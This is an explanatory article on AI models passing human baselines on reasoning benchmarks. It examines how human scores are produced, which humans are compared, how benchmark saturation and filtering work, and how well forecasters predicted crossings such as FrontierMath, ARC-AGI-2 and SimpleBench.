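# Whether AI systems surpass human raters on reasoning benchmarks, and what that implies for evaluation and deployment

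## What it means to score above human raters

A reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems on problems that take several steps to solve. The tasks range from logic puzzles and arithmetic to questions about dates or the meaning of a sentence. Each question, or item, has an answer that the benchmark counts as correct, listed in an answer key. A program reports the share of a model's answers that match the key. Many benchmarks also report a score for people who answered the same items. As of late 2026, the strongest models score above the average person on most of these benchmarks, which is the usual basis for the claim that AI has overtaken people at reasoning.

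The people who answer a benchmark's questions are usually called human raters, and their score is the human baseline. "Rater" is slightly misleading, since these people don't rate anything. Judging the quality of a model's output is a different job, and "grader" is a better word for someone who does it.

A human baseline helps readers interpret a model's score. On its own, a score of 76% could mean that a model has nearly mastered a hard subject, or that it fails a quarter of the questions any schoolchild could answer. Guessing also inflates scores: with four options per question, a model that knows nothing still gets about 25%. The score corrected for guessing is (*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *s* is the original score and *c* is the score expected from chance alone. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that on a set of four-option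 questions about Hindu mythology, the best model of the time scored about 76%, the average human about 61% and the best human 100%. After the correction, the model has 68% and the average human 48%, so the model's lead grows from 15 points to 20, while the best human is still far ahead of both.

*Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025) says human baselines are vital for researchers, users and policymakers interpreting AI test results. It also argues that existing methods are too loose and too poorly documented to reliably measure the difference between people and models, although claims of "super-human" performance are common.

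### One item, step by step

In *Chain of Code*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) work through an object-counting question: how many fruits does someone have if they own an orange, two peaches, an apple, three plums, a pepper and a violin? The solver has to exclude the pepper and the violin and add up the rest, 1 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 7. Counting kinds of fruit gives 4, and counting every object gives 9. Under exact-match scoring, the most common rule for items like this, "7" earns the full mark and any other answer earns nothing, however good the working. The score therefore measures agreement with the answer key, so a botanist, for whom a pepper is a fruit, would answer 8 and lose the mark.

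Early language models often failed such items when they had to answer immediately. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported a simple remedy. The usual prompt at the time showed the model a few sample questions with their answers, then posed a new question. Chain-of-thought prompting, also known as step-by-step prompting, adds the intermediate steps to the samples, and the model imitates the format. One of the paper's questions concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. With the usual prompt, the model answered 27. With worked samples, it wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered correctly.

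Wei and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning steps themselves caused the gains. In one test, models printed a row of dots in place of the steps, which gave them extra computation but no content. In another, models wrote the steps after the answer. Both variants did about as well as the ordinary prompt. The gains came only when the steps preceded the answer, and at the time only in models with around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or more. Developers have since trained models to write out such steps without any samples.

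### Which humans

"Above human level" can mean different things because benchmarks use four main human comparisons. The average rater's score is the mean of all the raters' scores, and the best rater is the one who scored highest. A domain expert has training in the subject. A panel pools several people's answers, usually by majority vote. The invented scores below, for ten yes-or-no items, show how much the four results can differ (1 marks a correct answer).

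| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| Rater B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 60% |
| Rater C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 40% |
| **Average rater** | | | | | | | | | | | **60%** |
| Panel (majority of A, B, C) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 90% |
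| Domain expert | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| **Model** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **70%** |

The model scores ten points above the average rater but below the best rater, the panel and the expert. The panel does better than any of its members because they make their mistakes on different items, so two correct votes usually outweigh one wrong one. The model also solves item 5, which all three raters missed, so a model can have a lower total than people and still solve items they miss.

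The order can differ in real data. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) had 73 people and more than 40 model set-ups read Reddit comments and decide whether the word "they" meant a group, nobody in particular or one specific person. The best model, Kimi K3, scored 94.5%, compared with 86.2% for a majority vote of 48 participants and an average of 78.5% for the 20 people whom Hartmann selected for good performance. Only one person beat the model, with a score of 95.7%.

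That last comparison needs some care because each person answered only 48 of the 174 items, and the top score among 73 people on so short a test partly reflects luck. A benchmark with more raters will tend to have a higher top score, even if the raters are no more able. Hartmann checked whether the top scorer had drawn easy items, but they seem to have been harder than average, since the best model scored 89.9% on them.

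The label "expert" can be just as unreliable. Participants from an online work platform who claimed expertise in English language scored 68.5%, while those who did not scored 69.0%. Local students Hartmann had picked for their results in linguistics classes averaged 80.8%, although English was their second language.

A panel's score depends on how the answers are pooled. For *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* (2025), the research group Epoch AI gave 23 very hard mathematics problems to about forty strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts at MIT, who worked in eight teams for four and a half hours. OpenAI's o4-mini, which other models have long since overtaken, solved 22% of the problems and beat the average team. It fell short of the teams' combined score, which counted a problem as solved if at least one team solved it. This pooling is generous because nobody had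 to work out which team was right.

Strict pooling, which counts an item as correct only if every rater gets it right, lowers the human score. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of short puzzles that people find easy, four people attempted each of 315 candidate items. Human performance on these items can validly be reported as 80.3%, the accuracy of a single rater, or as 50.5%, the share of items that all four raters got right.

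### Where the average rater comes from

The average human rater became a common point of comparison through BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark), released in 2022. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that it has 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions. The organizers wanted tasks they believed language models of the time could not do. The subjects range from linguistics and physics to social bias and software, and one task is to guess a film's title from a string of emojis. A team of human raters also did the tasks and could search the internet.

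At first, no model averaged as high as 20 across all tasks, on a scale where 0 meant poor performance and 100 meant very good performance, and none beat the best rater on any task. But PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, soon passed the average rater on 65% of the tasks, according to Synced's *Google & Stanford Team Applies Chain-of-Thought Prompting to Surpass Human Performance*.

Later in 2022, a team from Google and Stanford published BIG-Bench Hard, a subset of BIG-Bench. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova et al., 2023) lists the filters. The team dropped tasks that had more than three subtasks, had fewer than 103 examples, lacked a human baseline, or used scoring other than multiple choice or exact match. It then dropped every task on which a model had already beaten the average rater, which left 23 tasks, most with 250 items.

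The last filter kept only tasks on which every earlier model had scored at or below the average rater, so the initial gap on the 23 tasks is weak evidence of how models and people compared on reasoning in general. Selection also raised the human scores in *Humanity's First Exam*. The exam removed items that fewer than three of the four raters had solved, which increased single-rater accuracy from 80.3% to 90.8% on the 136 items that remained.

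Step-by-step prompting then closed much of the gap on BIG-Bench Hard. Synced reports that with this prompting, PaLM passed the average rater on 10 of the 23 tasks, OpenAI's InstructGPT on 15, and Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on computer code, on 17.

Averaged over the tasks, the average human rater scores 68% and the best rater 95%, with chance at 26%. *Chain of Code* gives the scores for each task. The last column shows results for text-davinci-003, a later relative of InstructGPT, with step-by-step prompting.

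| Task | Chance | Average rater | Best rater | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step arithmetic | 0 | 10 | 25 | 48 |
| Logical deduction | 23 | 40 | 89 | 66 |
| Object counting | 0 | 86 | 100 | 82 |
| Formal fallacies | 25 | 91 | 100 | 56 |
| All 23 tasks | 26 | 68 | 95 | 72 |

The best-rater figure of 95% is the mean of the top score on each task. Different people may have held those top scores, so the figure may be higher than any one person's average. The model's overall lead of four points over the average rater also combines very different results. It is well ahead on arithmetic but 35 points behind at spotting formal fallacies (arguments whose conclusion does not follow from the premises).

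The arithmetic row is the strangest. A typical item is ((−3 + 5 × 8 × −4) − (9 − 8 × −7)). The first bracket comes to −163 and the second to 65, so the answer is −228. Anyone with secondary-school mathematics, a pencil and some patience can work this out, yet the average rater scored 10% and the best rater 25%. A model therefore needed to score only slightly above 10% to beat the average rater. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the BIG-bench raters as relevant experts. Such low scores are hard to reconcile with that description, and the most likely explanation is that the raters hurried or gave up.

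Tools also complicate the comparison. Li and colleagues let text-davinci-003 write and run short programs, which raised its overall score from 72% to 84%. On the algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and sorting words, it scored 95%, above even the best-rater score of 92%. Li and colleagues concede that the raters had no access to code.

Today's models get nearly every item right on many of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, and researchers have moved on to harder benchmarks. Newer models have replaced those first compared with the average rater, but many headlines still use that comparison.

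### Two questions in one

The claim that AI beats human raters raises two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether models score higher than humans, and on which benchmarks, against which people and under what conditions. Published results can answer this if the human scores, the model scores and the answer key are sound. The second is whether a higher score shows that the model reasons better than the people it outscored, and whether it justifies relying on the model for work that resembles the test.

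Codex scored above the average human rater on 17 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. That result holds whatever explains it, but it doesn't show that Codex reasoned validly. Schaeffer and colleagues gave Codex worked examples for the benchmark's tasks in which the steps were nonsense but the final answers were correct. In one example, tomorrow's date was 11/12/2019, so today's was 11/12/2018. Averaged over the tasks, Codex did almost as well with these examples as with logically valid ones, and better than with no steps. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that something other than valid logic in the prompt drives much of the improvement.

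## When models passed human scores, and how well this was predicted

Models began to pass human scores years before chatbots were in common use. In February 2015, a Microsoft team led by Kaiming He described a network for ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. With five guesses per photograph, the network missed the right label 4.94% of the time. The human figure was 5.1%, from one person who had practised on the images. The table lists this crossing and some later ones, counting a crossing as the first published model score better than the published human score.

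| Benchmark | What it asks for | Released | Human score | First model score above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | The object in a photograph | 2010 | 94.9% | 95.1%, February 2015 |
| SQuAD | The phrase in a paragraph that answers a question | 2016 | 82.3% | 82.4%, January 2018 |
| SuperGLUE | Eight kinds of language-understanding task | 2019 | 89.8% | About 90%, January 2021 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 2020 | 89.8% | 90.0%, December 2023 |
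| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 2023 | 81.2% | 87.7%, December 2024 |
| SimpleBench | Everyday trick questions | 2024 | 83.7% | Between June and November 2026 |

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, reports two more benchmarks on which models reached or approached the human score during 2025. They are AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, and MMMU, a set of college-level questions with charts, diagrams or tables.

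These dates depend on which human score people choose. On MMMU, the best human expert scored 88.6%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was still 0.4 points short of that in February 2026. But a middling expert scored 82.6% and a weak one 76.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had already passed the middling expert in late 2025 with 83.2%. On GPQA Diamond, experts with doctorates recruited by OpenAI scored 69.7%, and OpenAI's o1 beat them in September 2024. The AI Index uses a higher human score of 81.2%, which o3 was the first to pass three months later.

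The model's score can depend just as much on the test method. Google's Gemini Ultra got its 90.0% on MMLU with a method that generated 32 worked answers per question. It scored 83.7%, six points below the human figure, with the usual prompt of five sample questions.

The table doesn't really support the common claim that models overtake people faster with each new test. Models took about five years to pass the human score on ImageNet, less than two each on SQuAD and SuperGLUE, more than three on MMLU, about one on GPQA Diamond and about two on SimpleBench. Models improved enormously over the period, but test makers also wrote much harder tests, and both affect how long models take to pass the human score.

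### The AI Index chart

The best-known chart of models passing human scores is in the AI Index, and it puts eleven benchmarks on one scale. For each year and benchmark, Stanford HAI divides the best model's score by the human baseline, so 100% means parity. On GPQA Diamond, the best score in 2025 was 93% and the human baseline is 81.2%, which gives a value of about 115%. The best model therefore scored about 15% higher than people in relative terms.

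The scale makes it easy to see when each line reaches the human baseline, but much harder to see how far above it a model is, because the lines have different ceilings. A perfect score would be 123% of the human baseline on GPQA Diamond but only 105% on ImageNet. If a model at the human baseline on ImageNet cut its errors by four-fifths, it would rise only from 100% to 104%. Most people would call that a large improvement, but it is barely visible on the chart.

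The chart does not correct for guessing, which inflates low scores. On GPQA Diamond, the 25% expected from chance would appear as 31% of human performance. Correcting for guessing raises the best model's score on that benchmark from 115% to 121% of human performance.

The line marked "human baseline" also represents different measures on different benchmarks. It is one practised labeller's score for ImageNet, an estimate of expert performance for MMLU, and the best score among several experts for MMMU. Each point shows the best model on that benchmark, so readers can't tell from the chart whether any single model has beaten all the human scores that the chart shows as beaten.

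The scaled figures are easy to confuse with ordinary scores, even in the AI Index. It reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, rose from about 60% in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025. Later in the same chapter, it reports that the top model in February 2026 repaired 76.8% of the faults. The first two figures are presumably percentages of a human baseline, and the third the share of faults repaired. The third also comes from a ranking that holds the surrounding software fixed, which may explain part of the difference.

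### Worn-out tests and their replacements

A benchmark is saturated when all the strong models score near 100%, so it can no longer distinguish between them. After BIG-Bench Hard became saturated, *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi et al., 2025) replaced each of its 23 tasks with a much harder one that tests a similar skill. At launch, the best general-purpose model scored 23.9% on the new benchmark. The best reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers, scored 54.2%.

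An earlier version of the paper gave 9.8% and 44.8% instead because it averaged the task scores differently. The lower figures are harmonic means, which drop sharply if a model does badly on any task. A model with 90% on one task and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50% and a harmonic mean of 18%. A later model's score can be compared with the launch scores only if both use the same average.

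Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, see falls like the one from near-perfect scores to 24% as a sign that gains are often specific to a benchmark and don't carry over to the kind of reasoning it is supposed to test. They concede that the new tasks may simply be harder. BIG-Bench Extra Hard was designed to be harder, and people's scores would probably fall too, so the fall alone is weak evidence that the earlier scores overstated the models' reasoning ability.

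Deveci and Ataman's count of benchmarks is more informative. They collected the 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to present their models, and checked whether any of the three companies' models had reached 80%. At least one model had done so on 27 of them. Of the other 25, 15 dated from 2025, 8 from 2024, and two were older tests of video understanding. Developers also tended to drop a benchmark once their models did well on it. Almost all the reasoning benchmarks that still looked hard in 2025 were new, though models had had less time to improve on the newer tests, and 80% isn't a human score.

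Composite scores go through the same cycle. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how the testing company Artificial Analysis replaced three of the ten tests in its Intelligence Index after models had largely mastered them. GPT-5.2 led the new version with a score of 51, which can't be compared with scores on the old version and doesn't mean that the model was halfway to a particular goal.

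### The record up to December 2026

Deveci and Ataman expected models to solve many of the unsolved benchmarks within one or two years. Models solved several of the hardest in about that time or less.

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems. Its top level, Tier 4, began with 50 research-level problems, each of which can take experts weeks. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported a record of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, one problem ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. In March 2026, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on Tier 4 and 50% on the easier Tiers 1–3. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on Tier 4 (more exactly, 97.6%). According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI had revised the benchmark in June, leaving 43 problems in Tier 4, two of them public.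 The score is consistent with solving 40 of the 41 private problems.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has seen many of its problems, which could have given its models an unfair advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro's results show no sign of one. Epoch AI tested it on 48 Tier 4 problems, and it solved 55% of the 20 withheld from OpenAI and 25% of the 28 that OpenAI had, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Tier 4 also has no average human score, so a model can't pass humans on it in the usual sense. A person who needs weeks for one problem would need a year or more to finish the test, and few mathematicians know all the fields it covers.

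ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, uses puzzles that ordinary people can do. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the yearly competition based on these puzzles, describes a study in which between two and ten people attempted each task. People without training solved every task, while the best competition entry of 2025 solved 24%.

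The large companies' models improved quickly after that. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% by February 2026, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November. Competition entries also caught up, despite running offline on limited hardware. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported that in the results of 4 December, the winner scored 91.25% on the private tasks and four teams passed 85%. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a strong entry that used a freely available model and scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard in twelve hours on four modest graphics chips.

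Whether 95.8% is above human level depends on which humans the score is compared with. The finding that people can solve every task pools the results of everyone who took part, much like the combined score of the teams in Epoch AI's mathematics contest, so it doesn't mean that any one person solved every task. By this pooled measure, human level is 100%, which no model has reached.

Accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from dozens of academic subjects, also rose quickly, from under 10% in 2024 to 38.3% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. *AI Benchmark Update* (2026), a news digest, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% in June 2026, eleven points ahead of the next model. If that figure is right, the top score passed Deveci and Ataman's 80% threshold within a year of their paper.

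The average person's lead over models lasted longest on SimpleBench. Its questions require only school knowledge but contain traps, and nine people averaged 83.7%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% in 2024. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview later scored 76.4%, according to an older copy of the SimpleBench leaderboard. In June 2026, Doroshenko's newsletter on AI benchmarks listed Claude Fable 5 at 81.9%, 1.8 points below the human average. By late November, the SimpleBench team had crossed out the statement on its website that people outperform every tested model.

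### Where people still lead

Lists of what AI can't do go out of date quickly, and some are already out of date when published. Stanford HAI wrote that as of 2025 no model had reached the human score of 74.4% on Video-MMMU, a test of learning from educational videos, and that the best had scored 66%. The leaderboard it used did not include the leading models. OpenAI had reported 84.6% for GPT-5 in August 2025, and Google reported 87.6% for Gemini 3 Pro that November.

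The gap in clock reading is better documented. ClockBench tests whether people and models can tell the time on 180 designs of analogue clock. People answered correctly about 90% of the time, and the best model in March 2026, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort, about 50%. When people were wrong, their median error was three minutes, while models' median errors ranged from about one hour to three hours, which suggests that models often confused the hands. Fu and colleagues, whose 2025 study the AI Index summarizes, found that confusing the hour and minute hands also made models worse at judging which way the hands pointed. Extra training on 5,000 artificial clock images helped with familiar designs but not with photographs or unusual dials.

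The March figures are for a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times. A 40-point gap is large, but a larger gap on FrontierMath Tier 4 closed in six months, so the March figures are weak evidence about the models of December 2026.

On ARC-AGI-2, a group of people still does slightly better than the best model. On other benchmarks, the remaining low scores are mostly on tests that people can't do either. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), with a budget of $300 per problem. That is above the human score, because nobody had solved any of the problems when they were chosen.

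### Extrapolating a curve

The simplest way to predict a crossing is to extend the line of past scores. A straight line won't do, because scores can't go above 100%. Progress on a benchmark tends to follow an S-curve: slow while models solve almost nothing, fast in the middle, and slow again near the top. The usual choice is the logistic curve,

*s*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*))),

where *s* is the score at time *t*, *m* is the date at which it reaches 50%, and *k* sets the steepness. The curve has a convenient property. The odds of success, *s* / (1 − *s*), grow by the same factor in each equal stretch of time, so two scores are enough to fix it.

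FrontierMath Tier 4 is a good test of S-curve forecasts, which here assume that the odds of a correct answer grow exponentially. The record score rose from 13% in October 2025 to 38% in March 2026, so the odds grew about fourfold in five months, from 0.15 to 0.61. At that rate they would have reached about 3.3 by September, a score of 77%. A straight line through the same two points gives 68%. The actual score was 97.6%, so the S-curve forecast was closer but still about 21 points too low. Epoch AI's revision of the problems in June may explain some of the difference, particularly if it removed faulty problems that no model could get right.

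Two points are too few for a reliable forecast, and more points help only if the trend stays the same. Forecasters also can't tell much from the early part of an S-curve about where it will level off. If the answer key contains mistakes, or some problems are far harder than the rest, scores may level off at 90% or 70%, and a forecaster who assumes they will reach 100% will overestimate later progress.

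Repeated attempts can also give advance warning. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* counted the problems in Tiers 1–3 that a model solved at least once over many runs (pass@k). GPT-5 solved 46% at least once in 32 runs. Only one of those problems had not been solved in any other run of any model, so more runs of the same models would have added little. ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 14 problems that nothing else had. About five months later, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the same tiers, close to GPT-5's total over 32 runs. What a model solves occasionally seems to be a fair guide to what its successors solve routinely, at least over a few months. The 70% limit in the title applied only to the models of late 2025, not to AI in general.

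### What forecasters expected

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. He published the results a year later in *AI Forecasting: One Year In*. When the forecasts were made, the best model scored 6.9% on MATH, a set of school competition problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the actual score was 67.5%.

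The MATH forecast was far too low, but it was reasonable at the time. The benchmark's creators had written that making models bigger would be an impractical route to strong mathematical reasoning if current trends continued, which they didn't. Google's Minerva, which set the new record in the last day or so before the deadline, combined a very large model with extra training on mathematical text, step-by-step prompting and a vote among many sampled answers. Forecasters extrapolating from earlier models couldn't have accounted for this, because nobody had yet combined these methods. The same forecasters had predicted 52% for June 2025, so progress they expected to take four years took one.

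Steinhardt ran further rounds, and the forecasters did better once they had raised their expectations. Other groups made much the same mistake, though. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, asked two groups about AI benchmarks as part of a large tournament on global risks. One group consisted of specialists. The other consisted of superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The Institute later worked out the probability that each group had given to what actually happened by mid-2025:

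| Outcome by mid-2025 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups were too cautious on all four questions, and the superforecasters were further off each time. One reason may be that superforecasters usually do well by assuming that things will change slowly. The four misses are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be, because all four outcomes depended on the same general progress in language models.

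In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Institute moved beyond benchmarks and asked when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among respondents told to assume that this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Past underestimates are a reason to suspect that these dates are too late, but those concerned test scores, and doing every part of a job involves far more than a test can cover.

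Scores averaged across tasks are easier to predict than scores on single tasks. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI fitted curves relating scores to the amount of computation used in training, then checked them against models trained with ten times more. The predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the average BIG-Bench Hard score and 18 points for individual BIG-bench tasks.

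Averaging helps because an overestimate on one task cancels an underestimate on another. If the errors on the 23 tasks were independent, averaging would cut the error from 18 points to about 4. The actual error of 6 points suggests that the errors are partly shared, which would happen if a new model can be better or worse than its training computation implies. The single-task error is more worrying for predicting when models will pass human scores. On a task where scores rise 20 points a year, an error of 18 points moves the predicted date by almost a year. Owen's method also requires a forecast of how much computation developers will use, and it doesn't account for improvements like Minerva's that come from better methods.

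### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

Some abilities appeared to be unpredictable in principle. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) reported that on a number of tasks, small and somewhat larger models scored no better than chance, but scores rose steeply above a certain size. If abilities really arrive like this, nobody can use the scores of smaller models to predict when larger ones will pass human scores.

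Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long (a token is a word, part of a word or a digit), and the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Under exact-match scoring, the answer counts only if all ten tokens are right, which happens with probability *p*^10.

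| Probability that each token is right | Share of answers exactly right |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

A model whose per-token accuracy *p* improves steadily from 0.80 to 0.99 goes from failing nearly every problem to solving nearly every one. If people score 80% on the task, the model passes them when *p* reaches about 0.978. It scores far below people at 0.95 and well above them at 0.99. Over the same range, the number of wrong tokens per answer falls gradually from 2 to 0.1.

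Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the idea on arithmetic with OpenAI's GPT-3 models. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens differed from the correct one, performance improved smoothly instead of jumping. With larger test sets, they also found that small models whose exact-match scores had looked like zero were slightly above chance. In BIG-bench, more than 92% of the reported jumps occurred under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives no credit for a near miss. They also produced artificial jumps in image models by choosing a harsh enough metric.

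Wei defended emergence by arguing that the harsh metric is often the one people care about. A sum or a bank account number with one wrong digit is wrong. If a model goes from 35% to 90% of answers fully correct, its usefulness has changed abruptly, even though its accuracy per token rose smoothly. That's a good point about usefulness, but a forecaster who tracks the smooth measure can still predict the jump. OpenAI did something like this before it released GPT-4, when it used models trained with up to a thousand times less computation to predict how often GPT-4 would pass a subset of programming tests.

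A stronger reply is that some jumps remain under continuous metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues compared models by their loss, which measures how badly they predict ordinary text. On some tasks, models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a threshold, and this pattern held when they replaced accuracy with continuous metrics.

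Schaeffer and another group of colleagues later examined why scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict. A model's probability for the correct option may rise smoothly while its probability for a tempting wrong option rises too. Whether the model answers correctly depends on the difference between the two, which is much harder to predict than either probability alone. Many of the benchmarks in the record of crossings are multiple-choice, including MMLU and GPQA Diamond. So the metric explains a large share of the sudden jumps, probably most of them, but knowing this doesn't make every crossing easy to forecast.

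### Tests built from what models fail

Test makers usually want a benchmark that current models do badly on, and many get one by removing what those models can already do. BIG-Bench Hard did this, and Humanity's Last Exam rejected questions that leading models answered correctly. Bloom chose the Erdős problems from 652 that were still open, partly for their difficulty.

This makes the starting score too low, even for the models used in the filtering. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. It fails about 50 in a trial run, and the test makers keep only those, so its official score is 0%. If it took the test again, it would score about 50% without having improved. Real questions vary more in difficulty, so the increase would be smaller, but this effect probably explains some of the early rise on filtered benchmarks.

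The filter also widens the initial gap between models and people, because it removes questions that models answer well and has little effect on people's scores. Task selection in ARC-AGI-2 favours people too, because the benchmark includes only tasks that people can solve.

A low first score on a benchmark is weak evidence that high scores are far off. R&D World reported that every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with no stated rules, when it launched in March 2026. ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% by September under its standard set-up. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether models can come up with new ideas. Its first scores will probably be low too.

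None of this is a reason to doubt the later results in which models passed the human score. Choosing questions because older models got them wrong doesn't make a benchmark easier for newer models, and it makes the benchmark harder for them if they share some of the older models' weaknesses.

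## How the human score is produced

A human baseline is the result of a small experiment. Researchers recruit people, pay them, explain the task, set a time limit, decide which tools to allow and combine the answers into one score. Each choice can move the score by several points, but papers often leave out the details. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. About half gave no human score, another 28 gave a score without stating how many people took part, and only one mentioned a time limit.

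*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemistry and biology tests, would fill most of these gaps. Developers who follow it state how many people they tested, how they recruited them, what qualifications and resources those people had, and how the human test differed from the model's.

### Recruitment and pay

Models passed the human score on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, in January 2021. That score, 89.8%, averages results that several teams collected in different ways. *SuperGLUE* (2019) took the human scores for four tasks from earlier papers. For the rest, its creators hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Workers practised on 30 examples per task, and only those who scored at or above the median took the real test. Five of them then answered each of 100 questions per task, and the majority answer counted.

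*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) argues that baselines like this one are too unreliable to support claims of superhuman performance. The table gives details of the baselines for five of the tasks, along with the highest score among the five leading models of the time.

| Task | Who answered | Hourly pay | How answers were combined | Human score | Best model |
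|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | Selected crowd workers, 100 questions | $23.75 | Majority of five | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | Screened annotators, 500 questions | $17 | Majority of five | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| ReCoRD: reading with common sense | 2,257 crowd workers | $3.60 | Not given | 91.7 | 96.4 |
| MultiRC: questions that need several sentences | Four native speakers, 166 questions | Not given | Majority vote | 81.8 | 89.6 |
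| WiC: does a word mean the same in two sentences? | One annotator per set of 100 questions | Not given | Average | 80.0 | 77.7 |

Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that low pay lowered some human scores, particularly on ReCoRD. That is plausible, but these figures can't show it because the tasks differ in difficulty. ReCoRD's low-paid workers scored higher than BoolQ's well-paid ones. Tedeschi and colleagues also mention an 18.2% human error rate on MultiRC, but the human score of 81.8 is an F1 score, which balances missed answers against false alarms and doesn't convert directly into an error rate.

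Effort seems to matter when the task is long. In *Watson & Holmes*, Leelawat and Griffin (2026) had five computer science students at University College London solve eleven cases from a detective board game. The students earned the London Living Wage for their time, so they had no reason to rush, and the best scorer on each case earned double. Students who took 75 minutes per case scored about 0.60 points higher than those who took 50, a large difference when the average was 1.43 on a scale up to 3. Five students are too few to tell whether the extra time raised scores or the abler students were also more patient. Leelawat and Griffin suspect that the prize discouraged students who saw little chance of winning it.

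Bonuses can also encourage people to give up on hard problems. For ARC-AGI-2, the coloured-grid puzzles, ARC Prize gave people 90 minutes and paid them $5 for each task they solved, plus a fee for attending. As noted in a discussion under the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, people could earn the most by skipping hard puzzles quickly, an incentive the models did not have.

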